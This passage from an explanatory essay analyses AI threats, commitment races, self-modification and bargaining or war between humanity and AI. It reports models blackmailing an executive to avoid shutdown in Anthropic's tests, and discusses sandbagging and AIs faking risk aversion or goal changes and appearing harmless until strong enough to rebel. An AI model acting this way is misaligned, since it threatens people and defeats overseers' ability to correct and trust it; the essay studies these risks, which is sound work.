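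A vengeful AI doesn't have to bind itself. If its s is zero towards a target that pays and above 0.1 towards one that refuses, both the threat and the assurance are credible. Macé and colleagues suggest that training could favour spite as a commitment device. If it does, the example implies that it should favour vengefulness over hatred of everybody wherever the spite has to extract payments. This is somewhat reassuring for targets that comply but bad for those that refuse, because a selfish AI whose threat has failed would rather not carry it out, whereas a vengeful one wants to.

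### What happens when targets might refuse

If every target gave in to a credible threat, nobody would have to carry one out. Schelling says that violence is most successful when people threaten it and don't use it. But targets don't always give in. A target may not believe the threat, may never receive it, may doubt that complying will help, or may have adopted a policy of never giving in.

Suppose the AI has committed itself and thinks its target will refuse with probability q. It gains 4 with probability 1 − q and loses 1 with probability q, so on average it gains

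4(1 − q) − q = 4 − 5q

which is positive as long as q is below 0.8. The table shows what happens if the AI can choose whether to threaten a hundred such targets, and does so only when it expects to gain.

| Chance that a target refuses (q) | AI's average gain per threat | Does the AI make the threats? | Threats carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | Yes | 30 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes | 70 |
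| 0.9 | −0.5 | No | 0 |

With q at 0.3, the AI carries out its threat in three cases out of ten. It doesn't enjoy the harm and loses 1 unit each time, but it accepts these losses because it gains more from the seven targets who give in. A rational plan can therefore cause suffering that nobody wants for its own sake.

This can happen even when the AI is rational and well informed, but bad information makes it worse. If the AI believed q was 0.3 when the true figure was 0.9, it would make all hundred threats and carry out ninety of them. Threats are also less worthwhile when the harm takes more resources to inflict. If inflicting it used up 20 units, threats would be worthwhile only when q was below one in six. An AI that can create suffering with few resources, for instance by changing some settings in a simulation, would find threats worthwhile even when most of its targets refuse.

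Making commitments more reliable could therefore increase the harm. If targets were so sceptical that 90% of them refused, the AI wouldn't bother to threaten anyone. If a new technology let it prove its commitment and refusals fell to 30%, the AI would make the threats, and thirty of its hundred targets would suffer. Clifton warns that improving AI systems' ability to commit could lead more parties to commit to threats and increase overall losses. The number of victims falls back towards zero only when credibility is nearly perfect and almost everyone gives in.

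Once the target refuses, both sides would prefer to see the threat dropped, unless the threatener is vengeful. Schelling points out that this may still be impossible, because a commitment the threatener could easily drop wouldn't have been convincing. He recommends defining the conditions of a threat as precisely as possible, so that the target can see the threatener has no room to make excuses. An AI that followed this advice by writing the threat into a program it couldn't change would also be unable to spare the target.

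### Commitment races

Commitments often favour whoever makes them first. In the game of Chicken, if one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must either swerve or crash. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that AI systems could get caught in a race to commit first.

His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves unless they expect this to invite too many more. If such an agent finds out that its rival has already committed to an aggressive demand, its best response is to yield, so it may want to commit before finding out. Being first in this race depends on what each agent has learned about the others, not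 necessarily on who commits earlier in time.

Two agents can easily commit before either learns of the other's commitment. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter in a culture where the words "cross my heart" make an offer final. Each letter binds its writer once signed, but the other person doesn't know about it until it arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are stuck with incompatible demands and can't make a deal.

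Neither side has to be reckless for this to happen. In the earlier game of Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. A driver who thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will swerve expects 2.4 from going straight and 2.2 from swerving. If both drivers reason this way, they will crash.

Agents could also commit to incompatible ideas of fairness. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but use different formulas to decide what counts as a reasonable request. As an invented example, suppose they have 10 units to divide, a fight would leave both with nothing, and one of them has no use for more than 5. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which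 gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, gives 6.67 to the AI that can use everything and 3.33 to the other. If each AI adopts the formula that happens to favour it, each sees the other's demand as bullying and they go to war, although neither set out to exploit anyone.

Kokotajlo worries that an AI with good values could get into fights like this, and that we might then wish we had built a paperclip maximiser. A war between two AIs that only want paperclips would destroy paperclips, but if one of the AIs cared about people, the punishments its opponent had committed to would probably involve people.

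### An AI that rewrites its own goals

According to the indifference argument, training is unlikely to produce an AI that wants people to suffer. Miller and colleagues describe how an AI could later give itself that desire. An AI that wants paperclips would normally keep that goal, but it might get more paperclips by changing its goals if other agents would then treat it better.

They expect most cases to involve three conditions. The AI must expect the change to be worthwhile by the standard of its old goals. It must care how other agents will treat it. And those agents must be able to see its goals, at least partly, since an unnoticed change can't influence them. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had similarly suggested that an AI might add a desire for costly revenge to its goals and reveal it to an opponent as a deterrent.

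In the example, an AI that cares only about paperclips could give itself an s of 0.2 towards anyone who refuses its demands. This would make its threat of harm credible, and if fewer than 80% of targets refused, it could expect to end up with more paperclips. Although it would make the change to get more paperclips, it would then want to hurt those who refused as an end in itself, and would act on that desire even when doing so produced no paperclips.

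An AI could also change its own preferences to protect itself. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might make itself hate giving in to blackmail so much that blackmailers leave it alone. It might also make itself unforgiving, for example by becoming unable to bear getting less than $80 when splitting a $100 prize, though two such agents would both leave with nothing. If an AI that had made itself vengeful threatened one that had made itself unable to give in, the threat would fail and the vengeful AI would carry it out.

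According to Miller and colleagues, how much an AI would change its goals depends on its rivals. An AI that was by far the most powerful agent around would have no reason to change them, since it wouldn't need to worry about how others treated it. One that faced a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes. AIs that had to use every advantage to survive might give up almost everything they originally wanted.

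There are several reasons to doubt that this would often produce cruelty. An AI that could bind its future actions directly wouldn't need to change what it wants. Faking the change would be better still for the AI. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that changes its goals publicly but hides a program that will later switch them back. Rivals would know that the AI had a reason to fake the change, and if they suspected it had, they would discount the change and the AI would gain less from making it. The AI could also make itself trustworthy or kind in the same way, if that made others more willing to cooperate. Even an AI that wanted to be a better blackmailer would need its victims to believe that it would spare them if they gave in, so it would have a reason to choose vengefulness over general hatred.

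Self-modification may also make reputation less useful as an alternative. A person who breaks a promise is left with a damaged reputation, but an AI could rewrite itself afterwards to be visibly honest. It therefore has less to lose by cheating, and others have less reason to expect that concern for its reputation will keep it honest.

### Would very capable agents avoid all this?

Kokotajlo argues that even a highly intelligent AI might fail to foresee and avoid these disasters, because the pressure to commit early works against careful thought. All the agents would benefit if everyone waited and learned more, but each can gain an advantage by committing while the others are still thinking. An AI might therefore make its most important commitments before it was wise enough to make them well. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he says he isn't certain that the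 problem is a big one.

According to Clifton, very capable AIs that couldn't trust each other's promises might let rivals inspect copies of them to check their commitments. They might also build a successor together whose goal was to carry out a treaty. These abilities wouldn't always prevent incompatible commitments, though, because an agent sometimes has to commit before it knows what the others have committed to. AIs might also become able to start destructive conflicts well before they learned to inspect one another.

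Clifton suggests that agents could add a fallback to their commitments, such as a rule to bargain again under a different procedure if their demands prove incompatible. Two AIs with different ideas of fairness could avoid a war this way, but only if both had thought of it before binding themselves.

Kokotajlo argues that AIs might carry out terrible threats even though people seldom do so against each other. An AI could make an unbreakable vow just by editing its code, he says, and some AIs would be harder to retaliate against than any human. He adds that people do make brutal threats where there is no authority to stop them. However, if an AI can easily commit to a threat, its target can also easily commit to refusing.

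Foresight seems more likely to prevent ordinary extortion than to prevent commitment races. An AI that could predict each target's answer would threaten only the targets who would pay, and would never have to hurt anyone. Targets who knew this would have a reason to become agents that refuse, which would make threatening them pointless. Carried-out threats would then come mostly from errors, such as misjudging a target or failing to notice that the target had already committed to refusing. More capable agents should make fewer of these errors, but each error could do far more damage.

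### Blackmail by current models

In experiments, language models have made threats without being told to. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. According to a summary of the results reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail, corporate espionage or, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death, when pursuing their goals required it.

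In the best-known scenario, a model that manages a company's email finds emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's original report, *Agentic Misalignment*, gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The typical message was a threat of the kind Schelling describes. Exposing the affair would not in itself have helped the model, but the executive had a strong reason to keep it secret, and the model offered not to reveal it if he cancelled the shutdown.

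The main criticism is that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately left the models few options and put the important facts close together, which may have made blackmail an unusually obvious move. A model might also have treated the emails as a story and written what it thought should happen next. But Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55.1% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real and only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test, the opposite of what one might expect if it had only been playing along with a story. However, a model's statements about what it believes aren't always reliable. Anthropic also knew of no blackmail of this kind in real use when it published the results.

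Newer models have done better on these tests. Anthropic reported later in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never behaved this way in them. But the model sometimes remarked that a situation looked like a test, so part of the improvement may come from recognising that it was being tested.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that a language model can use threats as a means to an end without being trained in malice. They provide much less evidence about whether it would carry a threat out, because the researchers scored the message the model sent and didn't have the executive refuse. They also don't show whether any of the models were spiteful, since each had something to gain from the blackmail. A test for vengefulness could give the model one last chance to send the email after the executive has refused and the shutdown has become irreversible. A model that wanted only to survive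 would have no reason to send it, unless it thought this would help other AI systems or make later threats more credible.

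## War and bargaining between humanity and AI

An AI that wants resources held by humans can fight for them or make a deal. Fighting destroys things that either side could have used, so it seems odd that two rational parties would ever choose it. Fearon (1995) posed this puzzle for states in *Rationalist explanations for war* and showed that, under very broad conditions, rational states have some settlement that both prefer to a risky and costly war. His reasoning applies equally well to a dispute between humanity and an AI.

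### The bargaining range

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity and an AI both want resources worth 1 in total, and that the winner of a war would take everything. The AI has a 0.6 chance of winning, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, a war gives the AI 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and humanity 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The AI prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.5 to war, and humanity prefers any that leaves it more than 0.3, which means giving the AI less than 0.7. Any split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both.

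This range is 0.2 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from war. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.9, the range would move up to between 0.8 and 1 but stay as wide. In this model, a stronger AI gets a larger share, but its strength alone doesn't cause a war. Spite can narrow the range or remove it, as in the earlier division of 10.

According to *Rationalist explanations for war*, essentially two things can stop rational states from reaching a settlement. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit credibly to a deal that both prefer. The AI Safety Book's *Conflict* adds disputes over something the parties can't divide. Clifton gives the example of two countries that both want a holy site. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. With the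 numbers above, a draw that gave the AI a 0.6 chance of winning would be worth 0.6 to the AI and 0.4 to humans, which is better than war for both. But humans who lost the draw would have nothing, and war would still be worth 0.3 to them, so they would fight unless something bound them to the result. Indivisibility is therefore another commitment problem.

### Disagreement about who would win

If both sides are optimistic, the range can disappear. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while humans put it at 0.5. The AI expects 0.7 from a war after costs and won't accept less. Humans expect 0.4, so they won't give the AI more than 0.6, and no split satisfies both. With these costs, there is no deal whenever the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 0.2 above the humans' estimate.

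The two sides can't necessarily fix this by sharing information. A weak AI would like to seem strong, so humans have reason to doubt an AI that says it is strong. Clifton points out that proving one's strength can also be dangerous if the proof reveals a weakness or a secret technology. For instance, if an AI could win only by exploiting a flaw it had found in military computers, demonstrating the flaw would give humans a chance to repair it.

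The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that humans and AI are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war. He considers AIs with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours and who can anticipate what others will do. They wouldn't need a government to fight a war, since most wars today are civil wars. Their strength would be hard to judge because nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war between humans and AI. The weapons might also be largely digital, and AI systems sometimes use surprising strategies in new situations.

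Goldstein acknowledges that a war can be hard to predict without the two sides disagreeing about it. But he argues that humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, and that people who see AI as a docile tool may be certain they would win. Humans who were certain of winning would give up at most 0.1 to avoid a war, which is what they would lose by fighting even if they won. An AI that correctly put its chance of winning at 0.6 would want at least 0.5.

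Goldstein's argument depends heavily on this overconfidence, because peace is easier to reach when both sides are too pessimistic. If the AI put its chance of winning at 0.5 and humans put the AI's chance at 0.8, any split that gave the AI between 0.4 and 0.9 would satisfy both. Uncertainty alone is no reason to expect both sides to be too optimistic. Human overconfidence is plausible, but it might not last once AI systems had shown what they could do.

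### Power shifts

A war can also happen when both sides know the odds but expect them to change. Suppose resources are worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the resources from both. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. Each side still loses 0.1 by fighting.

A war now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to humans. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 in the first period. In the second period, the AI could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it would leave them at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to humans, which is less than war, so they strike first.

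Both sides could do better than an early war, which is worth only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI. If the AI let humans have everything in the first period and 0.4 in the second, humans would get 1.4 and the AI would get 0.6. The AI could promise this, but once it had a 0.9 chance of winning a war, it would have no reason to keep the promise. It could instead solve the problem by committing not to become more powerful, if humans could enforce the commitment.

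The shift has to be large to cause a war. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.7, humans could get up to 0.4 in the second period and 1.4 overall, so a deal would be possible. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a large shift: AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may eventually speed up their own improvement. He also cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift, so sudden jumps are the most dangerous. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor is one of his examples of a state acting before its rival could make such a jump.

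Some compromises would shift the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would give humans an advantage in every later dispute, as letting the AI improve itself, even a little, would for the AI. Goldstein expects off switches and self-improvement to be central points of dispute, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off and to want more ability.

The comparison with Iraq is imperfect because humans are building the rising power themselves. Developers can decline to train a stronger AI, whereas Israel couldn't end Iraq's nuclear programme by changing its own plans. Competition between developers makes this difficult, but it is still an option short of war. The AI would get only 0.5 from a war in the first period but at least 0.8 in the second if it could wait, so it has a reason to avoid an early fight and seem harmless. If humans didn't see the shift coming,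 they wouldn't start a preventive war and might end up much weaker later.

### Missing focal points

Two sides that are already at war may still want to limit it. In Goldstein's version of this choice, each side chooses between limited and total war, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to the AI:

| | Humans fight a limited war | Humans fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
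| **AI fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back and fight a limited war, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back gives an average payoff of 0.4q and total war gives 0.1 + 0.2q. Holding back is better only when q is above one-half, so each side needs some reason to expect the other to hold back.

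Human enemies often limit a war at a focal point, a limit obvious enough that each side expects the other to recognise it. Schelling's examples include shorelines and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such limits work best when each side can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein worries that an AI might have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return for the AI sparing theirs. Data centres may also be inside human cities, where an attack on the AI would kill people.

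An AI trained on human writing would at least recognise the familiar limits on war, since it would have read about the Geneva Conventions and the taboo on nuclear weapons. It would probably also have things it wanted to keep, such as computers and power plants. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal for published "price lists", and suggests that such a list could match each human city with a particular cluster of computers. This might create a focal point where none existed. But if the AI cared only about paperclips, the harms would still be unequal, because the people it held could face something far worse than being left with nothing, which is all the AI would face if it lost its computers.

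### Enemies that don't fight

People and groups with opposed aims usually coexist. Rival companies compete for customers, most neighbouring states don't try to move their borders, and humans ignore most of the species they could wipe out. Goldstein himself starts by observing that most conflicts don't end in war. This is a good objection to inferring war merely from an AI having different goals.

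It is less convincing as a prediction of lasting peace. Human rivals generally know a lot about each other, and their relative strength changes slowly. Goldstein argues that peace among humans depends on fragile institutions and habits that may not carry over to AI. A low risk can also add up. With a 1% chance of war each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one war in a century would be about 63%. Coexistence can also be on very bad terms, as it is for animals whose forest we clear without meaning them harm.

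### How a war could become a suffering risk

Most wars between humans and AI would not be suffering risks. Humans might win, surrender or die out. Even a lifetime of misery for everyone alive today would be too little suffering to count, as with the cruel regime discussed earlier. To count, a war would have to lead to far more victims or far longer suffering, and somebody would need a reason to cause that suffering.

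Threats could supply that reason. In *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that several of the largest suffering risks in expectation involve agents deliberately causing great suffering. In the earlier example, the AI has a 0.6 chance of winning. Suppose a war also carries a 1% chance of an atrocity that humans consider as bad as losing 50, on the scale where all the disputed resources are worth 1. This lowers the value of war to humans by 0.5, from 0.3 to −0.2. They would now rather hand over everything than fight, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1.

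The AI's power to hurt therefore makes a deal easier to find and lets the AI demand more. It also makes war less likely, but far worse if it happens. If humans don't believe the threat, they will still insist on 0.3, and an AI that has committed to demanding 0.9 will start a war. Whether that war leads to vast suffering depends on whether the AI carries out its threat and on how many minds it can hurt.

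AIs might also be victims of a war with humanity. Goldstein expects humans to see AIs as an out-group and cites research on why people sometimes enjoy an out-group's pain. If the AIs could suffer, victorious humans might treat them cruelly.

### Would a far stronger AI need threats?

An AI that was certain to win could just take what it wanted. Suppose humanity's total surrender is worth 1 to an AI that has a 0.99 chance of winning a war and would lose only 0.001 by fighting. War is then worth 0.989 to it, so even total surrender would give it only 0.011 more. A threat could gain it very little, and a commitment to carry the threat out would be a nuisance. Goldstein leaves such AIs out of his analysis for a similar reason: humans don't bargain with ants when they step on an anthill. If an AI gains control this way, the likely results for humanity are defeat and perhaps extinction, unless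 the AI is spiteful or its other projects involve minds that suffer.

One reply is that AI systems may for some time be dangerous but not sure to win. Goldstein calls this a wide "middle" of the range of AI capabilities. An AI at this level could gain a lot by frightening its opponents. Clifton adds that rivals may be under pressure to act quickly early on. An AI might be able to build a successor that others could inspect and trust, but if this took a long time, it could fall dangerously far behind.

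However, an AI in this middle period might not yet be able to cause astronomical suffering. If it is too weak to defeat humanity, it probably doesn't control enough computers to run enormous numbers of minds. The period matters more if the AI makes commitments that it later carries out. It could vow that, once it has the means, it will punish those who resist, hoping to make them give in now. After winning, it would probably keep such a vow only if it had bound itself irrevocably or was vengeful. The period's length also matters, because a very sudden rise in AI capabilities would leave little time for anyone to make threats.

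### Coercing an AI that protects people

The other reply is that the target of coercion might be another AI rather than humans. Suppose a powerful aligned AI is protecting people, and a misaligned AI of similar strength wants its resources. The misaligned AI can't just take them, so it has a reason to coerce the aligned one. It can do this by threatening to harm people, or to create digital minds and make them suffer. Humans may be far too weak to affect the conflict themselves, but the aligned AI cares what happens to them.

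Macé, Clifton and colleagues claim that a war between AIs can make the future much less valuable if at least one of them is sufficiently aligned. If one of the AIs cares what humans want, a war can destroy resources it would have used well, and its enemy has a reason to target the things we value. If none of them care, they will ignore human preferences whether or not they fight, so a war makes little difference to us. Their claim is about the future's overall value, and a war between indifferent AIs could still cause suffering, since they might run conscious simulations to plan it.

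Stefan Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that aligning AI systems isn't enough to address the risk of bargaining failure between them. For example, two AIs that faithfully serve mutually hostile governments could each threaten the other country's citizens. *The polarity problem* warns that long wars between superintelligent AIs could make humanity a "civilian casualty" even if many of the AIs were aligned.

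Partial success in alignment could lead to more suffering than complete failure. An AI that protects people, but is only strong enough to resist an enemy and not to defeat it, gives that enemy a reason to take hostages, which an unopposed paperclip AI would not have. But the same protector might also save everyone's lives, negotiate a good deal, or shield people so well that nobody could reach them. A protector much stronger than its rivals would largely remove the problem. The hostage scenario requires AIs of fairly equal strength, a way to harm minds the protector can't shield, and a breakdown in bargaining, but it doesn't require any AI to want suffering for its own sake.

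### Measuring AI and giving it legal standing

To reduce disagreement about who would win, Goldstein recommends better tests of the capabilities that matter in a war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that involve AI. He also suggests designing AIs that analyse evidence as humans do. Testing will be less useful if the AI doesn't cooperate. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, says that sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately does badly on a task, is quickly becoming a real concern.

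Accurate measurement could even cause a war. In the two-period example, humans strike first because they know the AI's chance of winning will rise to 0.9. If they had expected it to rise only to 0.7, they could have kept the peace, though they would have regretted it later. Measurement is safer when combined with Goldstein's other proposal, which is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow and stop AI systems from improving themselves. Developers who learned that an AI's chance of winning was set to rise could then slow its growth instead of attacking it, but any developer that ignored the limit could gain an advantage over the others.

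Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that humans and AIs can trade. In the model, a war costs more if it cuts off profitable trade. If losing trade raised the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 on each side, the AI that put its chance of winning at 0.8 would accept 0.6, and the humans who put it at 0.5 would offer up to 0.7. They could then reach a deal despite their disagreement. He goes further and considers citizenship for AIs, or a democratic AI state with its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. A territory would give both sides a border to respect, and democracies almost never fight one another.

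Evidence about democracies and trading partners comes from human societies and might not hold for AIs that copy themselves and think much faster than people. Rights could also cause the sort of power shift that leads to war, since an AI that can own property can become richer and stronger. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* objects that legal autonomy would let ambitious AIs outcompete humans in the economy. Making AIs more like us also creates a risk of suffering. AI civilians who could feel pain might help both sides agree on limits, but they would also be potential hostages.

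### Paying an AI to cooperate

A misaligned AI that expects developers to shut it down or retrain it has little to lose by rebelling. Forethought proposes to give it something to lose by paying it for its work. It could spend the money as it liked, subject to some vetting, as long as it cooperated. Developers could also pay it to reveal its real goals, find security flaws or do safety research. They could promise to pay later for work that humans can't yet check.

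The AI would have to believe it would get the money. Developers control almost everything it sees, and some will make fake offers to test it. Forethought proposes remedies ranging from published honesty policies to a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. It considers a long record of actual payments the most important step. The AI might still doubt that anyone would pay it after society had changed radically, or after humans had learned to do without it.

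Some AIs might want things that are easy to provide. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a hypothetical AI that mainly wants a high reward score at the end of each task. If it doesn't care what happens to its deployed weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), developers could satisfy it very easily by giving it nearly the maximum score whenever they didn't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. The AI would then have little reason to cheat, and if it was partly aligned, its other motives might have more influence.

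This could backfire if the AI also had dangerous ambitions, because satisfying its other wants might leave it free to concentrate on them. It might also work less hard, although developers could test for that before deployment. The biggest practical difficulty is finding out what the AI wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes two trials with the model Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences. In one, it reluctantly chose an option that included a $50 donation to a charity. In the other, it made no choice. An AI that did want a high score might hide this for fear that developers would disapprove.

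### Making AI risk-averse

Paying an AI may be hopelessly expensive if it is risk-neutral, meaning that it values twice as many resources exactly twice as much. If such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, humans have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the last. In its main example, an AI with w dollars has a utility of

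1 − e^(−0.01w)

This rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. At $394 it is about 0.98, so gaining the rest of the universe would add almost nothing. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. If the AI thinks humans will pay with probability t, it will cooperate when t(1 − e^(−0.01w)) is greater than 0.5. The table gives the smallest offer that gets the AI to cooperate, with the risk-averse AI's payment rounded up to a whole dollar.

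| AI's confidence that humans will pay | Offer to a risk-neutral AI | Offer to a risk-averse AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% of the universe | $82 |
| 60% | 83% of the universe | $180 |
| 51% | 98% of the universe | $394 |
| 50% or less | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

Forethought calculates that $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. An AI with a much weaker aversion to risk would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be worth paying for a very capable worker. The formula would also make the AI hard to bribe. If it had a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developers and a 50% chance of getting the whole universe from somebody else, it would stay with its developers.

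The proposal's main limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that a risk-averse AI still rebels if it is more confident of winning than of being paid. Forethought accepts that its approach won't hold back an extremely powerful AI, but hopes that earlier systems would help humans align later ones. Payments are therefore most useful in the middle period, when an AI can do serious damage but isn't sure to win.

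Training might also fail to produce this attitude where it matters. Developers can offer an AI small gambles in training, but they can't safely offer it control of the world. Forethought reports early experiments in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes, but the language models tested had no real chance to take over. An ambitious AI that understood the training could also pretend to be risk-averse until it was strong enough to rebel. Forethought thinks the training would make such deception less likely but doesn't claim to rule it out.

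Too much risk aversion would itself be a problem, because the AI might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to earning a less certain wage. It could be especially dangerous in an AI that cared only about human welfare, which Forethought warns might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny risk of an even worse fate. Forethought recommends that companies avoid combining such risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare, and that they constrain any concern for welfare with rules and human instructions. The combination would also make an AI easier to coerce, since it might surrender a great deal to avoid even a small chance that an enemy would carry out a threat against the people it protects.

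## Making threats unprofitable or harmless

An AI that will give up a lot to protect people is a tempting target for threats, and one obvious defence is never to give in. In the example used earlier, a misaligned AI demands 4 units, and if the target refuses, it uses 1 unit to cause harm that the target considers as bad as losing 10. The threat gains the misaligned AI 4 − 5q units on average, where q is the chance that the target refuses. If q is 1, making the threat loses it 1 unit, so a selfish AI that knows this leaves the target alone.

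### Refusing every threat

Refusing to give in to threats protects a target only if threateners learn of this policy and believe it before they commit to their threats. Otherwise the two sides can end up with incompatible commitments, as in a commitment race. Each side could promise to back down if it discovers that their commitments conflict. But DiGiovanni (2026) points out in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the other side could then exploit this promise by demanding more.

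Whether refusing threats is the better policy depends on how many threateners go ahead anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target known to give in is always threatened and so loses 4. A target known to refuse is threatened with probability e and loses 10 when that happens. Refusing is better on average if 10e is less than 4, so e must be below 40%. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 10, e would have to be below one in 250. An AI that could make vast numbers of minds suffer could threaten harm on that scale, so refusing is much riskier when the threat is a suffering risk.

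The target also has to recognise a threat. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann thinks it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade. For instance, a supplier who stops deliveries until a customer pays more might be extorting the customer or just charging the market price. Baumann also warns that a firm commitment never to give in makes threateners worse off, so they might punish agents for adopting one, and would target what those agents really care about.

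Refusal doesn't deter an AI whose strength of spite (s) is above 0.1, because such an AI gains from inflicting the harm even when the target refuses. Refusing still stops the AI from getting the 4 units, but the victims suffer anyway.

### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers

Sometimes the other side asks for too much without threatening harm, and refusing leaves both sides with nothing. An agent that accepts any offer better than nothing will get mostly bad offers, but one that rejects everything it considers unfair will lose worthwhile deals to honest disagreement about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a compromise in which the agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up with less than it would have got from a fair one.

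One way to make threats unprofitable is to accept unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose two parties have 10 to divide, the responder considers 5 each fair, and the proposer wants to keep 6. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer gets 6p on average, which is less than 5 when p is below 5/6, or about 83%. If the responder accepts 82% of the time, the proposer averages 4.92, less than the 5 it would get from a fair split. If the proposer asks for 6 anyway, the responder averages 3.28, whereas it would get nothing by always refusing.

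For larger demands, p has to be lower. The table shows what happens at the exact limit, but the responder would accept slightly less often.

| Proposer keeps | Limit on the chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The last column shows what is lost under the rule when the parties disagree about fairness. A proposer who sincerely believes that 6 is its fair share loses as much as one trying to exploit the responder, and about one deal in six fails. If each side thinks it deserves 7, the responder believes the proposer should keep only 3. The responder then has to accept the proposer's demand for 7 less than 3/7 of the time, so more than half of the deals fail.

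A failed deal is more serious if it means a fight. If a refusal led to a fight that left each side with 2, the proposer would get 6p + 2(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that the responder accepts. To keep that average below 5, the responder would have to keep p below 75%. A disagreement over a single unit would then lead to a fight more than a quarter of the time.

Yudkowsky's own example involves no randomness. Two agents each get 12 if they cooperate fully and 8 if they reach no agreement. One considers 12 each fair, but the other thinks it should get 13 and leave 11. The first agent refuses that split but will accept 10 if the other gets 11. The other agent then gains nothing from its claim, since it could have had 12, and both still do better than 8. Deliberately wasting a little value is far safer than risking a war, but it requires a settlement that is worse for both sides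 by about the right amount and that both can find.

Even slight spite makes a penalty for unfair claims necessary. One commenter on the post suggested that each side should get whatever the other considers its fair share. If both think they deserve 6 out of 10, each gets 4 and they lose only 2 in total. But a party could then exaggerate its claim without losing anything, because this reduces only the other's share. Another commenter objected that "petty sadists", who mildly dislike others' gains, need a penalty to deter them. Without one, such an agent could claim everything and leave the other side with nothing. If an agent values each unit the other side loses at s units of its own, the penalty has to take more than s units from the agent for each unit its claim takes from the other side.

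The rule fails against a strongly spiteful proposer. A proposer with s = 0.5 values an equal split at 2.5 and a 6–4 split at 4, so the responder has to keep p below 62.5%. With s = 1, the proposer values an equal split at zero and a 6–4 split at 2, so any chance of acceptance makes the unfair offer worthwhile. With s above 1, the proposer prefers a refusal, which leaves both sides with nothing, to an equal split.

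### Surrogate goals

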